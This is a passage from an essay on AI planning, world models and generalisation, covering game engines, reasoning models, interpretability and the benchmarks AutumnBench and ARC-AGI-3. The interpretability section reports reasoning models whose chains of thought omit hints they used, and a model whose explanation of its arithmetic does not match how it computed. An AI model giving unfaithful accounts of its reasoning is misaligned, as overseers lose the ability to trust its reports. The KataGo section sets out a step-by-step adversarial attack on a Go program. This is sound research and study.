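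Suppose the network gives a routine move a probability of 0.70 and a queen sacrifice 0.05. After 100 simulations, the search has tried the routine move 90 times, with an average value of 0.10, and the sacrifice twice, with an average of 0.05. If c is 1.25, the routine move scores 0.10 + 1.25 × 0.70 × 10/91 = 0.196, and the sacrifice scores 0.05 + 1.25 × 0.05 × 10/3 = 0.258. The sacrifice has the higher score, so the search tries it again. This time it looks far enough ahead to reach a position that the network values at 0.95. The sacrifice's average rises to 0.35 and its score to about 0.51, so the search keeps trying it. At the end, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

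Klein's fire commanders also used recognition to think of an action, then tested it by imagining it. But a commander considered one action at a time and usually stopped at the first that worked, while AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second. Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, examined 70 million per second. AlphaZero still won 28 games of their 100-game match and drew the other 72, because its network directed the search to better moves.

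The search also trains the network. After each game of self-play, training adjusts the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p,

plus a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large. Here z is the result of the game and v is the value the network predicted. The search tried some moves more often than others, and π is the share of its attempts that went to each move, while p is the set of probabilities the network gave at first sight. The network thus learns to recognise immediately what the search had to work out. Human players learn patterns in a similar way when they remember an attack that somebody once had to calculate.

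AlphaZero has a perfect model of the game because its designers supplied the rules. It doesn't build a new model for each position, since the same rules apply to all of them. It also doesn't decide when to search. It ran 800 simulations per move in training and used a fixed time limit in the match, regardless of how obvious the best move was.

### Playing chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) measured how much the search contributes. Their tournament included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program with a similar design, each with and without search. The table gives the programs' ratings.

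| Program | First-sight move probabilities only | First-sight values only | With 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Based on Elo ratings, AlphaZero with search should score about 98% against a version of itself that plays the move its network gives the highest probability before any search. A version that uses only the network's evaluations of positions does better than the one that uses only move probabilities, but it still looks one move ahead, because it has to try each legal move on a simulated board.

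A network can play much better without searching if it learns from a stronger search. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the winning chances of every legal move in each position from 10 million human games. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single computer about 24 years. They trained a transformer to predict these estimates. Playing without search, it reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of chess puzzles in a test set, compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero with search. It can't have memorised most of the answers, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data.

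The program's rating against other programs was only 2299. This may be partly because they exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more effectively, or because the two groups of players have differently calibrated ratings. It also had trouble finishing games it was winning, and sometimes drew them. It had no record of its earlier moves, so when several moves looked certain to win, it might start one plan and switch to another on the next move. The researchers had to use Stockfish to choose among the winning moves.

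Later networks are stronger. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that BT4, a recent Leela network, plays at grandmaster level from its move probabilities alone. In an example from *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a related network recognised a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side can't break down, and found the only move that kept the draw. But the strongest chess programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela on a list for chess programs.

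Some of these networks may also look ahead internally. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues studied an earlier Leela network on puzzles with a single best line of play. A probe could identify the best move two turns ahead from the network's activity with 92% accuracy. Disturbing the activity on the square where that later move would land also made the network much worse at choosing its current move. The researchers had selected positions where looking ahead matters, so we can't tell from this result how often the network looks ahead.

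Chess networks that play without searching make it harder to argue that a system lacks foresight because it doesn't search. Their training data came from search, and they learned to reproduce much of what it found in a quick judgement. This works well for chess because the rules never change and positions are easy to generate. Rare medical cases are harder to learn this way because nobody can generate billions of realistic patient cases with the correct diagnoses.

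### Planning in a learned model

DeepMind's MuZero has to learn the rules of its environment, much as a doctor has to learn how the human body works. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced the rules built into AlphaZero's search with a trained network.

MuZero first converts what it observes into an internal state, s₀. For each imagined action a, it then calculates

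(rₖ, sₖ) = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ)

(pₖ, vₖ) = f(sₖ).

MuZero's function g predicts the immediate reward and the next internal state. The function f produces move probabilities and a value from that state, as AlphaZero's network does from a position on the board. Training compares the predictions for five steps ahead with the rewards and results that followed, and adjusts both functions together. Training doesn't require the internal state to resemble the real one, so MuZero may discard anything that doesn't affect the rewards or the choice of action.

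AlphaZero uses the rules during its search to work out the next position, exclude illegal moves and detect when a game has ended. MuZero has to learn all of this. It receives the list of legal moves only for the actual position, so its search could in principle include illegal moves from later positions, but it soon learns that such moves never occur. With its learned model, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. In 42 of 57 Atari video games, it also beat the best earlier program that did not plan.

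How much MuZero gained from longer searches depended on the game. In training, it searched for about 0.1 seconds per move. In Go, it kept improving as the researchers increased the search time to 10 seconds, and it did as well as a search that used the true rules. In the Atari games, longer searches helped only slightly, and the benefit stopped at about 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues think this may be because the learned model was less accurate for Atari. That fits Daw and colleagues' proposal that each step of planning in people and animals adds some inaccuracy. Even with a single simulation per move, which amounts to playing by first impression, MuZero did well in the Atari games.

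The Dreamer programs use a learned model differently, to train a second network that chooses the actions. *MuDreamer* (2024) explains that Dreamer's model learns from past experience to predict the next internal state, the reward, and whether the episode will continue. Dreamer then trains the second network on imaginary sequences generated with the model. *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025) notes that when Dreamer acts, it doesn't plan at each step, so the second network just picks an action. Dreamer does its deliberating in training, a bit like an athlete who rehearses a routine in her head and then performs it without thinking.

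*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that DreamerV3 handled over 150 tasks with the same settings. It was the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. Collecting diamonds requires many steps in sequence, such as making tools. However, *TransDreamerV3* (2025) points out that DreamerV3 succeeds only occasionally, possibly because it retains too little information about what happened earlier.

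MuZero and Dreamer each have a world model, but neither builds a new one for the situation at hand. Each learns its model over millions of steps in one environment and must learn again if the environment changes in a way that training didn't cover. MuZero searches before every move and Dreamer never does, so neither has to detect that a situation is unusual to decide whether to search.

### How reasoning models learn to write out steps

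The systems above each work in a specific game or simulated environment, but a language model can accept a problem on almost any subject. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of how it trained a reasoning model, R1. The main part of the training works as follows.

1. The language model receives a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics question.
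2. It writes several attempts, each with its own steps and a final answer.
3. The program rewards the attempts that reach the right answer, without judging the steps.
4. Training makes the tokens in better-than-average attempts more probable and those in worse-than-average attempts less probable.

The size of the adjustment for each attempt depends on

A = (r − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards),

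where r is the reward for that attempt. If 4 of 16 attempts are right and each earns 1 point, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. A right attempt then has an A of about 1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. If only one of the 16 is right, its A is about 3.9, so a rare success on a hard problem counts for more.

DeepSeek first tried this method alone, without giving the model any examples of good reasoning. The model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. During training, it began to write longer chains of thought, go back over earlier steps and try other approaches, because attempts that did so were more often right.

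Writing out intermediate steps helps partly because it gives the network more computation. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so a network with 60 layers can perform at most about 60 operations in sequence before it produces a token, however hard the question is. But each new token becomes part of the input for the next one, so after 1,000 tokens the network could have performed up to 60,000 operations in sequence. The network can also reread earlier results, so the text serves the same purpose as the working memory a person uses to multiply 17 by 24.

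A chain of thought can help a network compute an answer even if its words don't describe how the network does it. In 2024 Jacob Pfau and two colleagues trained small transformers to write a row of dots before answering. On two artificial tasks, the networks solved problems with the dots that they couldn't solve without them.

Reasoning models come closer to premise 2 than the game programs do. Their chains of thought often describe the particular situation, draw consequences from the description and revise it when something doesn't fit. Some systems also adjust how much reasoning they do. ChatGPT's version of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, sent each question to either a fast model or a reasoning model. It's less clear whether the written description works as a model of the situation, meaning that the answer depends on it and that it stays correct as the problem gets longer or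 stranger.

### The dispute over The Illusion of Thinking

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested this with puzzles they could lengthen without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 discs need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023. The other puzzles involved swapping two rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and taking actors and their agents across a river in a small boat. In the river puzzle, no actor may be with another actor's agent unless her own agent is there too.

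The researchers compared two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and DeepSeek-R1, with closely matched models that did not write a long chain of thought. They ran each model 25 times on each puzzle at each size, allowed up to 64,000 tokens, and checked every move with a simulator. The ordinary models did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, using fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but both kinds failed completely on the hardest.

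As the puzzles got harder, the reasoning models at first wrote longer chains of thought. But near the point where they began to fail, their chains became shorter, although they had plenty of tokens left. On easy puzzles, they often found the right solution early and then went on to explore wrong ones. Both findings suggest that the models were poor at judging how much thought a problem needed. Shojaee and colleagues also found that giving the models an explicit procedure for solving the puzzle didn't prevent them from failing as it got harder.

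Within days, Lawsen (2025) objected to the experiment's design in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. The most serious error was in the river puzzle, which has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the researchers counted every failure to solve it against the models. Lawsen also argued that the complete list of moves for larger towers exceeds the token limit. At about 10 tokens per move, the list for 13 discs takes about 82,000 tokens.

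The length limit can't explain most of the failures on the Tower of Hanoi. Most models collapsed before 9 discs, which need 511 moves, or about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen concedes this, and suggests that the models cut their answers short because they wrongly estimated how much they could write. In one replication, a model's output included the remark that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Small error rates also compound over a long list of moves. If a model gets 99.9% of moves right and its errors are independent, it has a 36% chance of completing 1,023 moves without a mistake.

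In his own test, Lawsen asked the models to write a short program that prints the moves for 15 discs. They did so with very high accuracy, using under 5,000 tokens, although the full solution has 32,767 moves. He admits that he ran too few trials for the result to be statistically reliable. The standard program for this puzzle appears in many textbooks, so a model may have recalled it without working anything out. The test shows that the models knew a correct method, but the original experiment tested whether they could carry one out.

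Some of the original evidence survives both objections. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with 5 discs, which takes 31 moves, but it failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, easily within the limit. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model's training data included few examples of this version, which would mean that familiarity mattered more than length. Lawsen argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because one simple rule gives each move in the Tower of Hanoi, while other puzzles require choosing among many possible moves. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

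Follow-up tests have supported parts of both positions. In July 2025 Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the river puzzle using only solvable versions, and reasoning models solved some with more than 100 pairs. But the models still began to fail at the Tower of Hanoi with about 8 discs, even when they could list the moves in stages instead of all at once.

In November, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues completed the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They gave a cheap, non-reasoning language model a rule for choosing moves and asked it for one move at a time. Ordinary software kept track of the discs and had several copies of the model vote on each move. The result shows that a system can avoid the collapse if something outside the model tracks the state of the puzzle and catches errors. But the researchers had already worked out the method and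 divided up the task, which is much of what an expert does when she builds a model. Neither follow-up tested the leading models of 2026, so neither shows whether those models would still fail without such help.

People would also make mistakes if they had to write out a thousand moves without a board. Shojaee and colleagues did not test any people, so we cannot use their results to compare the models with a careful expert.

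### Chain of thought outside its training distribution

In August 2025 Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University made a more direct argument for premise 4. They proposed that a chain of thought imitates patterns of reasoning in the training data, and so should fail when a problem departs from those patterns. They give the example of a language model that correctly explained why 1776 was a leap year, then concluded that the United States was founded in a normal year.

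The claim is hard to test on a commercial model because outsiders don't know what is in its training data. Zhao and colleagues instead trained very small networks from scratch on strings of letters. The networks learned to apply two operations to a string and write out the result of each in turn. One operation replaced each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, returning to A after Z. The other rotated the string by one position. For example, the first operation turns ABCD into NOPQ, and moving the last letter to the front then gives QNOP.

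The networks got every answer right on the kinds of problem in their training data. But after training on three of the four possible pairs of operations, they almost never solved the fourth, even though they had practised both of its operations. Networks trained only on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five. A little further training on the new kind of problem corrected the errors. Zhao and colleagues regard this training as a patch that extends the range of familiar problems without giving the network a general ability.

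The networks sometimes wrote the wrong steps and still reached the right answer. Changing the letters and moving them give the same result in either order, so a network can write these steps in the wrong order without affecting the final string. Anyone who checked only the final answers would have overestimated the networks.

The experiment shows that a model can learn to write correct steps without learning the rule behind them. Detkov and Thomson found something similar with family relationships. But we can't conclude much about frontier models from Zhao's experiment, because its networks learned only a few operations on letters, so almost any new problem lay outside their training distribution. They also learned by imitating worked examples, while reasoning models get further training that rewards correct answers on many kinds of problem. If a chain of thought combines familiar steps and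 the training data contain enough kinds of step, a model could solve many new problems without having a fully general method.

### Writing a program for the case

A program can make assumptions precise and track a situation for as long as it runs, so it avoids some of the weaknesses of a chain of thought. For example, Wong and colleagues' system for sports stories writes a small model and then runs it. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 textbook, van Duijn and colleagues define such systems as a language model plus a harness, the software around it.

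In October 2025, Wolfgang Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind combined this approach with the kind of search AlphaZero uses. Their system prepares to play a new game as follows.

1. The language model reads the rules in ordinary English, along with records of some sample games.
2. It writes a program in Python that lists the legal moves in any position, works out what each move leads to and recognises the end of the game.
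3. The system checks the program against the sample games, and the language model corrects any errors.
4. A tree search uses the program to look ahead and choose moves.

The researchers tried it on 10 board and card games. They invented four of the games for the experiment, so the language model can't have learned those from its training data. In half the games, some information was hidden from the players, as in most card games. For those, the language model also wrote code to estimate what the other players held. The system matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model that chose its moves directly, in 9 of the 10 games.

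This is closer to an expert's on-demand model than anything else in this section. The system builds an explicit model for an unfamiliar game, and the search uses it to work out consequences that nobody wrote down. An engineer can also read the program and find its mistakes. If premise 4 is about complete systems rather than networks alone, it is false for games like these.

However, the system received complete rules, and every game had a clear result. The doctor with the grey-faced patient had no list of rules, so she had to think of the anaesthetic spray herself. A program that left it out would have run without errors and given the wrong diagnosis. Testing the program against past cases might not reveal the omission, because few of them would involve the drug. The researchers also decided in advance that the system would write a program for every game. A language model with a tool for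 running code can decide when to use it, but it then has to recognise which problems need more than a direct answer.

### What happens inside the network

The steps a model writes out may not describe how it reaches its answer, so some researchers examine its internal activity. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced parts of the network with a more readable approximation, traced which internal features affected one another, and changed those features in the original network to check their findings.

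In one example, researchers gave a model the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it wrote the first word of that line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" but didn't rhyme. The model had therefore chosen the line's last word in advance and fitted the other words to it.

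This shows that a model trained to predict the next token can plan beyond it. But the plan covers only a few words, and rhyming couplets are common in the training data. Choosing the last word first is also a familiar technique among poets, so the model could have learned it as a habit, without needing to represent how a situation changes.

In another example, a model's explanation of its reasoning did not match what happened inside it. To add 36 and 59, the model used separate features for the rough size of the sum and for its last digit, much like the small arithmetic rules found in other language models. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method, in which 6 plus 9 makes 15 and you carry the 1. It had presumably learned to add during training and learned separately, from people's explanations, how to describe addition.

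Like the model, the experts in premise 1 find it hard to explain the grounds for their judgements. People may also give a textbook explanation for something they did another way. A mismatch between the explanation and the actual process matters more in a reasoning model, because users may treat its chain of thought as a record of how it reached its conclusion. In another 2025 study, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When the reasoning models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its chain of thought only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%.

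Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successful cases. These examples show that the model can plan ahead or wrongly describe how it does arithmetic, but not how often it does either.

Later work at Anthropic tested whether a model can report on its internal activity. In October 2025, Lindsey inserted the pattern of activity for a concept, such as "bread", into several Claude models and asked whether they noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time when the pattern was neither too weak nor too strong. It almost never reported an inserted concept when there was none. Its reports therefore sometimes depended on its internal activity, but they were unreliable.

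Human reasoning depends on a similar ability. According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, the brain does most of its work in specialised, unconscious processes. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, where many other processes can use it. People can describe the contents of the workspace, keep them in mind and reason with them. An expert's on-demand model would be in the workspace, while the processes behind her gestalt judgements would mostly be outside it.

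In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues reported evidence from causal tests that language models have representations that work somewhat like this, and that the models can put them into words. If changing a model's internal activity alters both what it reports and how it reasons, the report and the reasoning probably draw on the same information.

Such tests can't show that a model reports everything that affects its answer. In the addition example, the features that produced the sum never appeared in the explanation. The contents of a shared workspace can also be inaccurate or irrelevant. An expert can clearly picture the wrong diagnosis, and a language model could reason consistently from a representation that leaves out the one unusual fact about the case.

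## How far AI systems generalise to unfamiliar problems

The conclusion of the numbered argument is that current AI systems will fail on cases that an expert would handle. Researchers can test this by giving a system unfamiliar problems and counting its mistakes, even if they don't know what happens inside it. The results depend on how they count mistakes and on what makes the problems unfamiliar.

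### How an average hides rare cases

Suppose that the cases a system meets come in several kinds. Kind 1 makes up a share p₁ of them, the system gets a share e₁ of those wrong, and so on for the other kinds. The system's expected error is

E = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + p₃e₃ + …

If someone then uses the system in a place where the same kinds turn up in different proportions, q₁, q₂ and so on, its expected error there is

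E′ = q₁e₁ + q₂e₂ + q₃e₃ + …

A change in only the proportions of different kinds of cases is the mildest form of distribution shift. If the cases within a kind also look different from before, the error rate for that kind changes too, and the old test results are no longer enough to calculate the new overall error.

If one case in 10,000 is of a rare kind and a system fails on half of those, its average error is higher than that of a system that gets every rare case right by 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.00005, or 0.005 percentage points. If both systems get 2% of ordinary cases wrong, their average errors are about 2.005% and 2.000%. No test of ordinary size would detect the difference. A test of 10,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing no rare cases, and it takes about a million cases to get a hundred rare ones.

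Where the rare kind makes up one case in 20, the same system has an average error rate of 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 50% = 4.4%, more than twice as high as before. The average can also mislead even if the mix of cases stays the same. If a mistake on a rare case does a thousand times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the rare kind accounts for about 70% of the harm while adding almost nothing to the error rate.

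### Four kinds of unfamiliar case

A program that names the animal in a photograph can meet an unfamiliar picture in four ways.

1. The animal is rare. The training photographs include a few okapis among millions of cats and dogs.
2. The conditions have shifted. The animals are ordinary dogs, but a cheap camera took the pictures at night.
3. The combination is new. The program has learned from many cows and many beaches, but never from a cow on a beach.
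4. An opponent chose the picture. Someone altered a photograph of a cat, bit by bit, until the program called it a dog.

If a program fails to recognise a cow against an unfamiliar background, more data like the data it was trained on helps only if the program learns to separate animals from backgrounds. If someone alters a picture of a cat to fool the program, average error is the wrong measure, because an opponent looks for the cases with the highest error, however rare they are.

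### Odd photographs and altered tasks

Much of the early evidence came from programs that classify photographs. In 2019 Andrei Barbu and colleagues published ObjectNet, a set of 50,000 pictures that people took of household objects at home. The pictures show the objects from odd angles and in unusual places or positions, such as a chair lying on its back. Classifiers trained on ImageNet, the standard collection, were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on these pictures than on ImageNet's own.

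In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. But the classifiers that had done best on the old pictures also did best on the new ones, and plotting each classifier's new score against its old one gave close to a straight line. In 2021, John Miller and colleagues found similar lines for many other changes in the test data. So progress on familiar pictures usually carried over to unfamiliar ones, though these remained harder.

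Unlike earlier networks, CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, was almost as accurate on ObjectNet as on ImageNet. It had learned from 400 million captioned images from the internet. CLIP and an older network both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, but on ObjectNet CLIP scored 72.3% and the older network 32.6%. Alex Fang and colleagues later traced most of this robustness to the variety of CLIP's training images. This could mean that CLIP had become better at unfamiliar pictures, or that fewer pictures were unfamiliar to it.

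Researchers tested language models by changing the task while keeping the subject matter the same. In 2023 Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 familiar tasks with one rule altered, such as adding in base nine, where 27 + 62 makes 100. GPT-4 did better than chance on most of the altered tasks but much worse than on the originals. The same year, Tom McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It got 51% right when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding procedure is the same for both.

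McCoy's group repeated the test in 2024 with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its accuracy still depended on how probable the answer was, ranging from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. Even on the least likely messages, it did almost as well as GPT-4 had on the most likely ones. A current system that can run code could avoid the problem by writing a few lines to shift the letters back.

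These experiments show that the models relied on familiarity, but not that they relied on it more than a person would, since people are also slower and less accurate in base nine than in base ten.

### How a weak strategy beat a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid. A player captures a group of connected enemy stones by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. KataGo, a free program that combines a neural network with search, as AlphaZero does, plays Go better than any human.

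In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues describe how they beat the Go program KataGo. They froze a copy of KataGo and used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, solely to defeat that copy. The adversary's first successful trick exploited a technicality in the scoring rules, which impressed few Go players, but its next one captured stones.

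1. The adversary builds a group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring.
2. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from the outside.
3. The ring runs short of liberties. KataGo plays elsewhere, because its network still rates the ring as safe and the game as almost certainly won.
4. By the time KataGo responds, it can no longer save the ring, and the adversary captures it.

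The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It is very good at reaching this one kind of position but does not play Go well in general. More search did not remove the weakness, as the adversary could still win when KataGo examined up to ten million continuations before every move. As in AlphaZero, the network directs the search, so if it rates the ring as safe, the search examines few continuations that would save the ring.

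One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, learned the adversary's strategy by studying its games. He then used it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs convincingly, winning 14 of 15 games in one series against KataGo. So a person could understand the flaw, and programs that other developers had trained separately shared it.

Nobody has fully explained the flaw. One hypothesis is that the network estimates a group's safety by passing information from each stone to its neighbours. In a line or a branching shape, this information reaches each stone once. In a ring, it can travel back to where it started, so the network might count the same liberties twice. A player who knows the capture rule counts the empty points around the ring.

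### What retraining fixed

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attacks to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), members of the same group trained an existing adversary further against KataGo's December 2023 version, and the adversary won 65% of the games. In February 2024, the developer added positions from the newer attacks. Another adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 continuations per move.

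The attacks therefore became less reliable and each new one required more training, but they still used rings. The latest ring was larger and more oblong than the original, and the stones inside it formed different shapes. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* notes that these inner shapes matter little to correct play and that people handle all of them easily. Retraining seems to have taught KataGo about rings similar to those it had been shown, whereas a person who understands the danger can recognise it in a ring of any size. The researchers also trained a Go program based on a transformer, a different type of network from KataGo's, and a ring attack defeated it too.

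KataGo's failure is among the strongest evidence for the argument's conclusion. It had played tens of millions of games against itself and could search further ahead than any human, yet it missed a danger that an amateur can see. The failure also fits the finding that networks that learned Othello and taxi routes gave correct answers in nearly every case without having learned the exact rule.

### Whether an attack tells us about natural cases

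The ring attack shows that KataGo fails in certain positions, but the attack's success rate can't tell us how often those positions occur in ordinary games. They hardly ever do, which is why neither KataGo's training nor its games against strong players had exposed the problem. An opponent who can steer the game into such a position turns an error that affects perhaps one game in a million into one that affects nearly every game.

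People have also never faced the same test. The researchers could play against KataGo as often as they liked while it learned nothing from its defeats. A human champion would notice after a few losses that something was wrong with his rings of stones. But if researchers could stop him from learning and study him over millions of games, they would probably find a weakness too. Experiments on inattention and lookalike diagnoses have already found several weaknesses in doctors.

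The attack does show that a system can perform very well on average while having learned a rule that is wrong in some region it rarely encounters. The adversary found one such region and, with further training, several more nearby. Natural cases will sometimes fall into regions like these, and no amount of success on common cases can rule them out. Estimating how often this happens requires a record of natural cases, such as miles driven or patients seen.

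### Tests that require learning an unknown environment

An attack looks for one flaw in a system that has already learned its game. Other tests come closer to the ability in premise 2, because they put a system in a small, unfamiliar environment and measure how well it works out the rules.

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this kind called AutumnBench. It has 43 worlds made of coloured squares on a grid, including simple games and simulations of processes such as plant growth. The player first explores a world for as long as it likes, with no goal or score, and can reset the world at any time. The player then faces one of three tasks.

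1. It watches a sequence with parts of the picture hidden and chooses which of six options fills the gap in the last frame.
2. It acts in the same world while one of the rules changes at some point, and has to report when that happened.
3. It has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without being able to reset.

The second task is like noticing that a case is strange. A player can detect the change only if it had expectations based on the old rules.

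Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five reasoning models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. The human score was higher than every model's on every world and every type of task. About 20 people attempted each problem, and the researchers used the 80th percentile of their results as the human score, to discount people who had made little effort. This score is therefore higher than a typical person's. On a task that a player either completes or fails, it is full marks even if only five of 20 people succeed. Each model had a single attempt at each problem.

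How players explored is more informative than their scores. About an eighth of people's different actions were resets, and another eighth were waiting and watching. The two combined made up at most 7% for any model, and Claude never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat part of what they had just done, like an experimenter who changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. The models did this much less. Some models also detected during the test that the world contradicted a rule they had inferred, but still answered according to that rule.

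Extra computation did not reliably improve scores. When the researchers ranked the five models by cost per problem, scores rose steadily with cost in 25 worlds but not in the other 18. All five models are now more than a year old, and results from a similar test with a longer record show how much can change in that time.

### The task and the scoring in ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the latest test from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of general intelligence. The test consists of 135 small games that the foundation invented for it. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Each has several levels. The first is easy, and later ones require the player to combine what they have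 learned. The foundation publishes 25 of the games and keeps the other 110 private.

The score measures how efficiently a player learns. If a person needs h actions to complete a level and the AI system needs a actions, the system's score for the level is

S = (h / a)²,

with a limit on how much it can gain by being faster than the person. Thinking is free, and only moves in the game count. A system that takes ten times as many actions as the person gets 1% for that level. Later levels count for more, since the second has twice the weight of the first, the third three times, and so on.

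For example, a game with six levels has a total weight of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21. A system that completes the first three levels, using twice as many actions as a person, scores 6/21 × 0.25, or about 7%. One that completes only the first level, at the human pace, scores 1/21, or about 5%. The best model in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.50%. A system would average about the same if it completed only the easy first level, at the human pace, in one game out of ten.

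### How well people do

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the about ten members of the public who tried each game completed it. The foundation dropped games that didn't meet this standard. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games. All ten people who tried one game completed it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did. Across the 25 games, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, and the private games are harder.

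For each level, h is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, so it also leaves out the people who failed. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's count, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported at the launch. It switched to the median in April because one lucky choice could set the standard, and the switch raised scores by only about half a percentage point. A system that scores 100% therefore completes every level of every game at least as efficiently as the median successful player, which hardly any of the people in the study could have done.

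### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best official score on ARC-AGI-3, 7.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Five days later, OpenAI objected to how ARC Prize had tested its model. The official set-up discarded the model's reasoning after each action, so at every move it had to work out the game again from its earlier replies. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company kept the earlier reasoning and, when the record grew too long, had it summarised instead of cut off.

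With these settings GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%. This may not be directly comparable with the 7.8% score, because the increase would be nearly fivefold and OpenAI's title describes a threefold one. The improvement is clearer in one game, where no leading model had got past the first of six levels in the official tests. GPT-5.6 Sol now completed all six, as had eight of the 11 people who tried the game.

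François Chollet, who designed the original ARC test, accepted such settings as fair if the developer offers them to every customer and did not make them for this test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Software written for the games themselves does not meet that standard. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness from Duke University that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The harness's developers had supplied part of the understanding behind the higher score.

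OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports its scores on the 55 private games used to test commercial models. It scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own method of retaining and condensing the model's reasoning. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

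At the same level of effort, the model scored 98.6% with its earlier reasoning and 62.7% without it. Its later moves seem to depend on what it had already worked out, much as a person doing 17 × 24 depends on remembering the partial results. The two set-ups may also differ in other ways, so the missing reasoning may not explain the whole gap. ARC Prize also reports that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of the state and plan its moves. This is very close to a description of a world model that it can call on. No one has published a test that alters these rules and checks whether the moves change accordingly, as researchers did with the Othello network.

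### Whether the games were still unfamiliar

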